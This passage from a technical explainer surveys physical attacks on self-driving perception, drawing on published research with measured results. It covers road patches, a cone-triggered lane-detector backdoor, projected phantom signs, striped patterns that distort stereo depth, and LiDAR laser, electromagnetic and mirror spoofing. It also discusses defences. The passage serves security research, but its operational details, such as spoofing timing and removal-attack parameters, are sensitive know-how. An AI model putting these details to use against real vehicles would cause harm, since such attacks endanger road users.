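According to the lab, Tesla's software filtered out false lane detections, tested some parameters and built a virtual map in which the controller located the car. But the lanes on this map came from the same camera detections, so the map could not serve as an independent check on them. The lab argued that the car should recognise and ignore a lane that leads into oncoming traffic.

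In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, Tesla called the test "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot". Overriding Autopilot helps only if the driver notices the error in time, and the lab did not report how much time the driver had.

Ordinary objects can also trigger lane errors if an attacker has tampered with the detector's training data. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) tested a network trained to misread lanes when traffic cones are present. The attack worked in 57 of 100 photographs taken on four closed roads, by day and by night. Patterns on the road surface can also create false objects, as with the posters in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), which look like part of the road but make camera-based detectors report objects that don't exist.

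### Maps built while driving

Detailed stored maps are expensive to make and quickly go out of date, so some companies have the car build a map as it drives. A neural network combines images from cameras all around the car and outputs road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings as lines seen from above. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* that such networks tend to draw symmetrical roads.

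At a fork, one edge of the road curves away while the other stays straight. Even without an attack, a network called MapTR drew about a third of 100 such scenes as symmetrical, and another, VectorMapNet, drew 60 of 100 that way. These networks use nearby lines as evidence for each line they draw, so when the curving edge is hard to see, they tend to copy the straight edge opposite.

An attacker can exploit this by obscuring where the edge begins to curve, using glare from a bright torch at the roadside or a printed board. The attack can make a turn disappear from the map, or make the edge turn too early, so the car might hit the real edge. Lou and colleagues simulated both methods on 100 recorded scenes and gave the resulting maps to a path planner. They also set up a real torch and board at eight places on closed roads.

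| | No attack | Torch | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes where the planner could not reach a goal | 27% | 44% | 44% |
| Recorded scenes with a planned path across the real road edge | 10% | 27% | 21% |
| Real scenes where a turn disappeared | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Real scenes where the edge turned too early | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Much of the torch's effect on unsafe paths did not depend on knowing about the symmetry bias. A random search for torch positions that ignored the bias still raised the share of scenes with unsafe paths to 22%. Knowing about the bias helped more in making goals unreachable, where the random search reached only 34%.

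Small map errors can greatly affect planning. When the torch made edges turn early, the map's average accuracy score fell only from 47.1% to 44.4%, but the share of scenes with unsafe paths nearly tripled.

The real-world test was not closed-loop, because the researchers gave MapTR images recorded from one position in each scene and the car did not use the false map to drive. The interference also fades once the car passes the torch or board, so later frames might correct the map in time. In two night scenes, the board had no effect, while the torch still made turns disappear from the map. In another test, a passing vehicle blocked the view of the turn and caused the same error without any attack.

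The network's uncertainty may not reveal a false map. Lou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the mapping network MapTR by randomly switching off parts of it and measuring how much its output varied. Uncertainty was 0.178 when the network wrongly mapped an asymmetrical road as symmetrical, and 0.464 when it mapped a road as asymmetrical. An alarm based on this measure would therefore respond less strongly when the map omits a fork than when it shows one.

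*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) proposes a similar defence against the Dirty Road Patch, on the grounds that such attacks usually produce abnormal perception output. The MapTR figures show that a network can be most certain when it is wrong, but they don't refute the paper, because they come from a different network and from scenes without an attack.

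### Stored maps, other cars and the driver

A correct stored map would contradict both a bent lane and a missing turn. To use it, the car must know its own position and heading, which an attacker may also falsify. Even an ordinary heading error can cause a mismatch. An error of 1.7° shifts a straight line by 0.9 m at 30 m, as much as the false bend in the example above. Comparing the lines' shapes would help, because a heading error rotates a straight line but doesn't bend it. Sato and colleagues still expect false alarms from position errors and from the lane detector's ordinary mistakes.

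When Sato and colleagues wrote, Level 2 systems generally used neither stored lane maps nor LiDAR, which can detect lane paint by how it reflects laser light. LiDAR may help only partly. The attacks by Lou and colleagues had less effect on a map-building network that combined LiDAR and cameras, but up to 27% of scenes still had an unreachable goal and up to 18% had an unsafe path. These rates include failures that would occur without an attack.

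Some companies merge the maps made by their cars into one shared map. Lou and colleagues warn that a false map could spread to other vehicles this way, although they did not test it. Averaging over many cars removes errors that vary from car to car. But if every car uses a similar network and passes the same board, their maps may all omit the same turn, and the shared map would then match each car's mistaken one.

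The paths of other cars could be a more independent check. A car driving straight over the patch conflicts with a detected bend in the lane, and cars turning off the road conflict with a map that shows no turn there. However, the Dirty Road Patch tests assume at least five seconds of clear road ahead, so there may be no car to observe. A car ahead with the same software might also drift the same way, and a car that leaves the false lane might be changing lanes.

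Without a map, a second sensor or other traffic, the driver is the main remaining source of information. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people images of the road as it would appear 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane. Fewer than 15% said they would take over when shown the two less visible versions of the patch, about as many as for a clean repair patch. Drivers may also react more slowly when they rely on automation. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working.

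## Projected images and patterns that change apparent distance

A projected image can disappear within half a second, whereas stickers and road patches remain after an attack. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed in *Phantom of the ADAS* that commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) could mistake a flat projection for a real pedestrian or sign. More recent attacks use repeating patterns to make a real obstacle appear closer or farther away than it is. Both kinds of attack exploit the fact that cameras do not measure distance directly.

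### Flat images taken for solid objects

Nassi and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's onboard computer. They also tested the Mobileye 630, an add-on camera that warns the driver but can't brake or steer.

In one test, researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car showed a pedestrian on its display and slowed to 14 mph. The first version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, from January 2020, also lists steering into the oncoming lane as a reaction to projected images.

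Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021, *Demo*) put a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road to stand in for a digital billboard. It played an advertisement to which they had added a stop sign for half a second. When the sign appeared in a corner of the screen, Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the road.

To find out how long an image has to last for the car to detect it, the researchers projected a stop sign onto a white screen 2 m in front of the Tesla for durations from one video frame (about 40 ms) to one second. The car detected every sign shown for longer than 416 ms. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2021) found in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* that the Mobileye needed only 100 ms. The project page for *Phantom of the ADAS* gives 125 ms for the stop sign that halted the Tesla, but that figure is probably for the Mobileye. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye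 autopilots duped by "phantoms"*, an account of the researchers' conference talk, gives 125 ms for the Mobileye and 400 ms for the Tesla.

A longer delay before the car accepts an object would filter out more projected images, but the car would also react later to real obstacles. At 60 km/h, it covers about 7 m in 416 ms.

In the Mobileye tests, the device accepted speed limit signs in the wrong colours but rejected all seven wrong shapes, from triangles to stars. When the researchers projected 21 mostly unusual speed limits, it displayed a limit for six of them, but five of those were the wrong number, such as 80 for 88 or 110 for 190. Projections could work at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night. On a city street with a 30 km/h limit, a projector on a drone made the device display 90 km/h.

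The Tesla also had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound. A flat picture of a pedestrian gives these sensors nothing to detect, so their readings conflicted with the camera's. Nassi and colleagues conclude that the car resolved the conflict by treating the image as real. They suggest on their project page that the reason was probably a "better safe than sorry" policy. The scene model was therefore both false and contradictory, but the contradiction didn't protect the car. The policy makes sense for real people, because they reflect radar waves only weakly and a missing echo is therefore poor evidence that the road is clear.

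In the television test, the sensors were less likely to give conflicting readings because a real object stood where the camera detected a sign, as it would with a false sign on a poster.

### A detector for projected signs

If a car can't afford to ignore an object that only the camera detects, it needs another way to recognise a fake. Nassi and colleagues proposed GhostBusters, a program that needs only the camera. Four small neural networks each examine one property of a detected sign:

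- **Context:** whether a sign would plausibly stand there, judged from the surroundings with the sign itself cut out.
- **Surface:** whether bricks, leaves or another unsuitable texture show through the sign.
- **Light:** whether the sign is brighter than a real one would be.
- **Depth:** how parts of the picture shift between frames as the car moves, since near objects shift more than distant ones.

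In GhostBusters, a further network combines the results of the others. The researchers trained the program on dashcam images of real signs, filmed on city streets at night, and of signs projected onto nine different surfaces. In testing, it recognised 99.4% of the projected signs without rejecting any real ones, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained for the same task. Without GhostBusters, projected signs fooled seven existing sign detectors in 81.2% to 99.7% of cases. With it, the average fell below 1%.

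The researchers set the program's threshold so that it would produce no false alarms, which makes their absence weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, zero errors would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with rejecting one real sign in 1,700. At that rate, a car that passes 200 signs a day would ignore a real one every eight or nine days on average.

The program also learned from projected signs, not from projected people or images on screens. Its depth network helps least with signs, because real signs are also flat. However, when the researchers optimised images to deceive the networks, the full program was on average more than 50% more accurate than its individual networks.

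In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested leading methods of estimating depth on almost 3,000 scenes containing pictures that look three-dimensional. The illusions fooled the methods whether they used one camera, two or several. Two cameras should reveal that a picture is flat, since they can measure distance by geometry, but the software must first work out which points in the two images match, and it can pair the wrong ones.

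### How two cameras measure distance

A stereo camera takes two pictures at the same moment from slightly different positions. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two pictures. This shift, measured in pixels, is the disparity d, and the distance is

Z = fB/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the separation between the cameras.

To find the disparity, the software first aligns the images so that matching points lie in the same row. It then compares a small window around a point in the left image with windows along that row in the right image and keeps the shift that gives the best match, as Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

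*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera separation of 0.3 m as common in real self-driving systems. With these values, a car 30 m ahead has a disparity of 1,000 × 0.3/30 = 10 pixels.

Now suppose that the back of the car has vertical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the image. A window shifted by 6 or 14 pixels looks the same as one shifted by the correct 10. If the software chooses 6, it calculates a distance of 300/6 = 50 m. If it chooses 14, it calculates 21.4 m. Gammelli and colleagues list repetitive patterns among the standard causes of ambiguous matches. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the ambiguity as

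C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns),

where C measures how badly the windows at point x match for a disparity d, s is the width of one repetition and n is any whole number.

A 4-pixel disparity error can make the car appear 20 m farther away but only 8.6 m closer, because distance is inversely proportional to disparity. *When 3DGS Meets Narrow Baselines* (2026) gives the fractional change in distance as −(δ/d)/(1 + δ/d), where d is the true disparity and δ is the error. Here, an error of −4 pixels increases the apparent distance by 67%, while an error of +4 pixels reduces it by 29%.

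The false distance also changes smoothly as the car approaches:

| True distance | Correct disparity | Width of one repetition | Distance if one repetition too low | Distance if one repetition too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 10 pixels | 4 pixels | 50 m | 21.4 m |
| 20 m | 15 pixels | 6 pixels | 33.3 m | 14.3 m |
| 10 m | 30 pixels | 12 pixels | 16.7 m | 7.1 m |

The disparity and the stripes grow at the same rate, so the false distance stays at 1.67 or 0.71 times the true distance. If the software makes the same error in every frame, the measured distance has no sudden jump that the tracker could reject.

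The calculated speed is wrong by the same factor. If the true gap closes at 10 m/s, the obstacle shown at 50 m appears to approach at 16.7 m/s. Dividing distance by speed still gives the correct 3 seconds until impact. But if the system combines the false 50 m with a correct speed from radar, it calculates 5 seconds and may brake too late.

### Repeating patterns tested on stereo cameras

Stereo software includes checks for bad matches. One check that Birchfield describes matches the right image back to the left and discards any point that doesn't return to where it started. A wrong match between stripes can pass this check, because an error of one repetition in each direction leads back to the starting point. Another check discards a match if a different shift fits almost as well. Perfectly identical stripes should fail this check, leaving the software with no distance estimate.

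To create a false distance, an attack must therefore make the wrong match look better than the right one. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample a scene in pixels and how they are calibrated. The edge of a stripe rarely falls at the same point within a pixel in both images, so the same stripe can have slightly different shades of grey in each. When matches would otherwise fit equally well, these small differences may determine which one the system chooses.

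Repeating a pattern isn't always enough to change the apparent distance. In *DepthVanish*, a plainly repeated patch 7 m away produced an estimate of 7.1 m, so the paper also optimised the gaps in the pattern. Bhupathiraju and colleagues needed only simple repeating patterns, without machine learning. They tested two widely used matching algorithms (BM and SGBM), three neural networks (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch) and two commercial cameras (the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435). With the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than it was.

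In a driving test of the attack, half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving software framework. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear closer than it was. A tracker may treat that part as a new object and start a new track for it, rather than reject the sudden change.

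In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. A car at that speed travels 5.6 m in half a second, so an attacker doesn't have to keep the pattern on the target for long.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues also evaluated SGM-DDC, a model that fuses stereo images with LiDAR data. The University of Florida reports the same fundamental vulnerability across the sensors, algorithms and AI models the team tested, so adding LiDAR to the depth calculation is not enough protection by itself. As in early fusion, the merged result may hide a conflict between the laser points and a false match. A LiDAR with its own detector would still measure the true distance, unless an attacker also spoofed its laser returns.

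Existing defences were ineffective, so the researchers developed one that detects and suppresses false depths using similarity scores, which measure how well the candidate matches fit. For the matching algorithms, the defence recognises repeated patterns and prevents the software from choosing a wrong distance. For the neural networks, the researchers changed the models to respond differently to such patterns.

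The defence could also help when there is no attacker, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same errors. But if the software discarded every distance measured on a surface with a repeating pattern, the car might have no distance for a fence directly ahead.

An attacker can also create false matches without a repeating pattern. *DoubleStar* (2021) aimed light at stereo cameras to create false nearby obstacles, which works because the software pairs similar features without identifying what they are. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, found that a scratched cover on one of the two cameras can create a dense false surface close to the car. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, covered a whole vehicle with a texture that blends it into the background in the stereo depth data. This is closer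 to a removal attack because the vehicle no longer stands out as a separate obstacle.

### Why a displaced obstacle is harder to reject

A self-driving car can reject a projected pedestrian by establishing that nobody is there, but that test can't expose a real obstacle that appears at the wrong distance. A car with a striped panel on its back is in a normal place on the road, has real depth and looks like a car. If the panel is printed, it also doesn't glow like a projection. The properties that GhostBusters checks would mostly indicate, correctly, that this car is real, but they wouldn't establish its distance.

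Other sensors also confirm that the car exists. Under late fusion, the overlap between the camera and LiDAR boxes depends on where the car appears in the image, not on the stereo distance, so the two boxes still match. The fusion program has two distances for one car. If it uses the LiDAR distance, the attack fails, but if it averages the two, the estimate is partly wrong. A self-driving car that relies on cameras alone has no LiDAR distance to compare with the stereo distance.

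Even if the software notices a conflict, it can't correct the scene model by deleting the object, as it could with a phantom, because a displaced car is a real obstacle. The software could always assume the shorter distance, which would protect against attacks that make obstacles look farther away. But an attacker could then trigger braking by making an obstacle look closer, just as the Tesla's apparent "better safe than sorry" policy made it brake for a projected pedestrian.

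The size of an object in the image can expose a large error in its estimated distance. In the example, a car 1.8 m wide at 30 m covers 60 pixels. If the software places the car at 50 m, it would have to be 3 m wide to cover 60 pixels, and at 21.4 m, 1.3 m wide. Neither width is plausible for an ordinary car. A 10% error is harder to detect because it gives a width of 1.6 or 2 m, which many real vehicles have. The check is weaker still for obstacles without a standard size, such as a load that has fallen from a lorry.

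## Laser spoofing of LiDAR

An attacker can send laser pulses to a LiDAR, and the receivers of many LiDARs can't distinguish these from real echoes. The projected images and repeating patterns that deceive cameras can't change how long a LiDAR's own pulses take to return.

### How a false pulse replaces a real echo

After each pulse, a LiDAR accepts light for a short time called the receive window. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, explain that an ordinary LiDAR can't tell whether light arriving in this window is an echo. The real echo from a car 30 m ahead arrives after 200 nanoseconds. A false pulse arriving after 133 nanoseconds makes the LiDAR register an object at 20 m.

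When the attacker's pulse and the real echo arrive in the same measurement window, the stronger one usually determines the distance. This favours the attacker, because a car's surface scatters the LiDAR's light in all directions and only a little of it returns, while the attacker's beam travels straight to the sensor. A LiDAR usually records one point per pulse, so a false point at 20 m, for example, replaces the real one at 30 m.

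Injecting a false object and removing a real one both rely on replacing real LiDAR points with spoofed ones. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can move points into the shape of a phantom object, or move a real object's points somewhere else. A false wall also deletes the points on the road behind it, just as a real wall would block the view.

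### Why injection needs the scan timing and removal does not

In the first LiDAR spoofing attack, in 2015, researchers received a LiDAR's pulses and sent them back. A relayed pulse arrives later than an echo from the attacker's position would, so the phantom object it creates can't appear closer to the car than the attacker.

To make a phantom object appear closer to the car than the attacker is, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire its next pulse. If the attacker is 50 m from the car and wants the phantom at 20 m, the false pulse must arrive 133 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. The pulse takes 167 nanoseconds to reach the car, so the attacker must send it about 33 nanoseconds before the LiDAR fires. The prediction must be precise, because an error of one nanosecond moves the false point by 15 cm.

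The attacker must also know which direction the LiDAR is firing in, because the software places each point in the direction of the outgoing pulse. Older spinning models fire in a fixed sequence, which *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) used to choose where false points would appear.

Researchers could inject about 10 false points into a LiDAR scan in 2017 and about 200 by the time of *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020). With better optics and electronics, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000, enough to form a recognisable car or person. But of the nine LiDARs they tested, they could inject a shape of their choice only on the Velodyne VLP-16. Earlier injection studies had tested almost only that model, so their results are weak evidence about other models.

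Removing real points requires less knowledge than injecting false ones because any wrong distance will do. An early method shone a strong continuous beam at the sensor, but it hid only a small metal plate, for less than four seconds. Sato and colleagues introduced the high-frequency removal attack, which sends a rapid stream of pulses. If the gaps between pulses are shorter than the receive window, at least one false pulse arrives in every window, no matter when the LiDAR fires. The attack removed more than 5,000 points from a 10 m by 10 m area, enough to hide five cars.

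These points scatter to random distances rather than vanish. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise from which software can't recover the scene. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full record of light received after each pulse, which contains more information than the finished points. The noise can at least reveal an ongoing attack, whereas an injected object leaves an orderly shape.

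### Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting

Many newer LiDARs use timing randomization, which varies the moment of each pulse unpredictably. If a pulse leaves 100 nanoseconds earlier or later than the attacker expected, the false point lands 15 m from its intended place, and a planned wall becomes a loose scatter of points. Timing randomization therefore stops attackers from injecting chosen shapes, but it doesn't stop high-frequency removal, which doesn't require the attacker to know when the LiDAR fires.

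Pulse fingerprinting lets a LiDAR check whether an echo comes from its own light. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but some models send pulses in pairs and vary the interval within each pair, for example from 300 to 480 nanoseconds. The receiver accepts only pairs with the expected interval. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that injects points to shift a car's estimated position, and names timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting as possible limits on the attack.

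A fast stream of false pulses contains many pairs, however, and some have the right interval by chance. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, give the probability of success under ideal conditions as

min(1, T_α/T_A),

where T_A is the gap between attack pulses and T_α is the error in the interval that the LiDAR tolerates. If the gap is ten times the tolerance, the attack moves about one point in ten. If the gap is no longer than the tolerance, it moves them all.

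Firing faster overheats the laser and makes its pulses weaker than the real echoes. Sato and colleagues' adaptive high-frequency removal attack fires its dense stream only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, so the laser can cool in between. The attacker needs only a rough estimate of the scan. At short range, the attack removed 100% and 96% of the points in a 20°-wide region on two LiDARs with fingerprinting, while the older method removed at most about 20%. The older method was enough against a third model because its fingerprinting was so lenient.

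| LiDAR | Injecting a chosen shape | High-frequency removal | Adaptive removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed firing times | Possible | Works | Not needed |
| Timing randomization | Fails | Works | Not needed |
| Pulse fingerprinting | Fails | Mostly fails | Works on the two models tested |

Manufacturers added both features to prevent interference between neighbouring LiDARs, not to stop attackers. Making fingerprints more complex is difficult because extra pulses would expose people's eyes to more laser power, while keeping the total power constant would shorten the sensor's range.

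Nonaka and colleagues propose a fingerprint that also varies the relative strength of the two pulses. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio of their strengths stays the same. A false pair must match both the ratio and the interval. In a test of the high-frequency attack with a pedestrian at 40 m, 73% of measurements were correct with this check and none were correct without it.

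The researchers ran the test indoors and applied the check afterwards to recorded data, so they haven't shown that it works in real time. They also didn't test an adaptive attack, in which the attacker would relay the LiDAR's own pulses and so send back the correct fingerprint.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Most earlier spoofing tests used stationary sensors, and none used a target moving faster than 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that follows a moving LiDAR and keeps its lasers aimed at it. On a private road, they drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a pedestrian standing 2 m from the lane. The device was 10 m from the pedestrian, and the attack began when the car was about 110 m from the device.

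A person drove the car at speeds of 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed. The researchers tested the older removal method on a Livox Horizon and the adaptive one on a Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. At 60 km/h, they measured these success rates:

| Distance to pedestrian | Older method | Detection rate without attack | Adaptive method | Detection rate without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
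| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The older method succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs 20 m to brake to a stop, not counting reaction time, so if it first detects a pedestrian at that distance, it cannot stop in time.

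The adaptive method always succeeded down to 40 m, which gives the car more room. Subtracting the braking distance leaves the system 20 m to react, or 1.2 seconds at this speed. Whether the car stops depends on how reliably the system detects the pedestrian from then on.

The adaptive method's results at short range are hard to interpret because the detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. Between 20 and 30 m, the attack succeeded half the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without it, so the attack had no measurable effect. Its effect is clearest beyond 50 m, where the detector never missed the pedestrian without an attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at shorter range mainly to their device, which starts the adaptive attack only when it detects the LiDAR's light and sometimes fails to detect it.

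The researchers tested injection on an older Velodyne VLP-32c, which has a predictable scan, by placing a false wall at a fixed spot on the road. With the car moving at 60 km/h, the LiDAR recorded an average of 1,016 false points at 20 to 30 m from the wall, but only 248 at 50 to 60 m. These are counts of points, not detections, so they don't measure how often a car would have braked.

Sato and colleagues note that, as with false and hidden traffic signs, injection may cause a reaction such as hard braking after only a few frames, while removal has to work for many frames in a row.

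### Closed-loop tests with Autoware

A person drove the car in the high-speed tests, so those tests could not show how a self-driving car would react. Sato and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, in which the open-source driving software Autoware controlled a small development vehicle. The vehicle carried the older VLP-32c LiDAR, and Autoware detected obstacles by grouping LiDAR points that were close together.

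In the removal test, the vehicle approached an inflatable car the size of an SUV at up to 5 km/h. It stopped 7 m away without an attack, but under attack it failed to detect the obstacle and drove into it. In the injection test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. The researchers kept the removal test slow to avoid damage, and 15 km/h was the highest speed they could test on that road.

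Sato and colleagues consider the same outcomes very likely at higher speeds. They base that conclusion on two sets of tests with different equipment, as the high-speed removal tests used newer LiDARs and neural-network detectors. Obstacle detection relied on LiDAR, so the crash doesn't show what a car would do if it compared LiDAR and camera detections.

A second LiDAR may not help much against spoofing. According to Sato and colleagues, LiDARs that scan the same area interfere with each other, so a car with several LiDARs probably scans each area with only one.

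### Nine detectors under simulated attack

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, June 2026) compared nine newer detectors. The researchers added simulated attacks to 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, each about 20 seconds long. The attacks lasted 3.2 seconds at a time, with equally long pauses between them.

To simulate injection, the researchers copied the LiDAR points of real vehicles and pasted them into other scenes. A program removed false points that real surfaces would hide and real points that the phantom vehicle would block. In the hardest setting, the phantom had 500 to 1,000 points and stayed in one place while the car drove towards it. To simulate removal, the program deleted points around a real vehicle at rates that Sato and colleagues had measured for the adaptive attack.

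An injection succeeded if a detector drew a 3D box whose overlap with the phantom's was at least 70% by volume. A removal succeeded if no box overlapped the real vehicle's by that much. The results for five of the detectors were:

| Detector | Data used | Accuracy score without attack | Injection, hardest fixed-in-world setting | Removal over 20° | Removal over 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One scan | 65.7 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
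| PHiM | One scan | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| LoGoNet | One scan and camera images | 68.6 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| MSF-8f | Eight successive scans | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| PTT | Current scan and a 32-frame history of detections | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The name MSF stands for "motion-guided sequential fusion", not multi-sensor fusion. MSF-8f combines LiDAR scans from different moments and uses no camera.

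LoGoNet uses camera images as well as LiDAR, yet it detected the phantom vehicle slightly more often than CenterPoint did. The simulated attacks changed only the LiDAR data, so the images showed no vehicle at that location. Zhang and colleagues explain that LoGoNet uses images to enrich the LiDAR data and doesn't explicitly check whether the two agree.

The overlap rule probably understates how effective injection would be in practice. If a detector places a correctly sized box 0.9 m too far forward on a 4.8 m long phantom, the overlap is only 68% and the injection counts as a failure, although the car might still brake. The same rule makes removal look more effective, because a real vehicle counts as hidden if its box is 0.9 m out of place.

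The simulation also assumes that an attacker can inject the exact shape of a vehicle. In the tests of nine LiDARs, this was possible only on the VLP-16, so the injection rates apply to cars whose LiDAR an attacker can control that precisely. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet checked their detector ranking with real spoofing equipment.

### Why better detectors accept phantom vehicles

Across the nine detectors, those that better resisted removal attacks generally also detected more phantom objects. The 60° attack deletes about 90% of the points in its region, and a more capable detector can resist it by recognising a vehicle from the remaining points or from earlier scans. The 20° attack deletes all the points in its region and succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time on every detector.

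Detectors that combine several LiDAR scans base their decisions mainly on the newest one. Earlier scans therefore give limited protection when a removal attack begins, but the detectors recover quickly once it ends. CenterPoint-4f, a version of CenterPoint that combines four scans, missed the target about 47% of the time when a 40° attack had affected only the newest scan. The miss rate rose to about 90% when all four were affected, then fell to about 15% as soon as the newest scan was clean, although the other three were still corrupted.

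Better detectors accept more phantoms, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a common training method. Developers copy the points of labelled vehicles from one scan and paste them into others to give the network more examples. Pasted vehicles can appear where they couldn't in a real scan, for instance where another object should block the view. A network trained this way may learn to accept any cluster of points shaped like a vehicle, even one that doesn't fit its surroundings, such as the cluster an injection attack produces.

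The researchers also considered whether the detectors' memory was the cause, since a false object stored there might influence later detections. To separate the two explanations, they added a small memory module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) to PHiM. LOT predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied, compares the prediction with the current data and filters out doubtful points before the detector looks for objects.

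LOT raised PHiM's accuracy without an attack from 49.0 to 54.3. (Both scores are lower than in the table because the researchers trained these versions on a twentieth of the data.) LOT reduced the success rate of 60° removal from 86.8% to 82.3% but hardly affected 20° removal, which still succeeded 99.9% of the time. With LOT, injection succeeded more often in five of the six settings, by up to 5.7 percentage points.

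Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the training explanation, because LOT filters the data before errors can build up in later stages. The evidence is indirect, since LOT made PHiM a better detector and better detectors tended to accept more phantoms anyway. Training the same detector with and without pasted vehicles would be a more direct test.

LOT also made its predictions from neighbouring parts of the same scan, not from earlier scans, so it couldn't treat a vehicle's sudden appearance on an empty stretch of road as evidence of an attack. A defence that used scans from several seconds might work better against injection.

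Raising the detector's confidence threshold wouldn't solve the problem either. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the accepted phantoms had confidence above 0.7, so a threshold high enough to reject them would also reject many real vehicles.

### Electromagnetic signals and mirrors

An attacker can also alter LiDAR data without a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with electromagnetic waves, which create false signals in a LiDAR's wiring. The attack injected more than 16,000 false points on the VLP-16 and removed at least some real points on all five LiDARs tested, even though four of the models use timing randomization and three of those also encode their pulses. Those features check the timing of light, but the electromagnetic attack can disturb other parts of the sensor. In one case, it falsified the readings of an internal temperature sensor,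 and the LiDAR then treated its points as invalid.

The attack doesn't need precise aim, but it has a short range. With a car moving at less than 10 km/h, the attack hid the attacker's vehicle in 87% of frames when the attacker followed closely and in 84% from the roadside, within about 4 m. Jin and colleagues did not test it on a commercial self-driving car. They also switched off two of the LiDARs completely, which should be easier for a car to detect than a few missing points.

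Mirrors redirect the LiDAR's own pulses. If a pulse hits a mirror 6 m away and then an object 4 m from the mirror, it returns by the same path after travelling 20 m in total. The LiDAR calculates distance as if the path were straight, so it records a point 10 m away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be nothing. A mirror can also deflect pulses away from an object, which makes the object disappear from the point cloud. Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting offer no protection because the light comes from the LiDAR itself.

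Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects outdoors. With the car stationary, a 60 by 40 cm mirror hid a traffic cone 4 m away in every trial, at four angles. The redirected pulses returned from the ground, and Autoware marked the area as free to drive through. The mirror attack is harder to detect than high-frequency removal because it replaces the cone's points with a plausible road surface instead of noise.

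In another test, six mirror tiles created a phantom that Autoware's detector classified as a car with 74% confidence. A vehicle driven by Autoware at 8 km/h stopped for such phantoms during a turn. The angle of the mirrors determined how early the phantom appeared, and at 30° the vehicle detected it so late that it braked abruptly.

A thermal camera could expose both tricks. In Yahia and colleagues' images, the mirror appeared as a cool rectangle against warmer asphalt, and the place where the LiDAR detected a phantom was the same temperature as the surrounding ground. The temperature difference between mirror and asphalt shrinks in hot weather, and small or distant mirrors are hard to make out at a thermal camera's low resolution.

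Yahia and colleagues also suggest a program that flags any object detected by the LiDAR but missing from the camera image. LoGoNet lacks such a check. The check could catch a phantom on an empty road, but it would be less useful if an attacker placed the false points to match something the camera detects.

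## Attacks on one sensor that the fused model accepts

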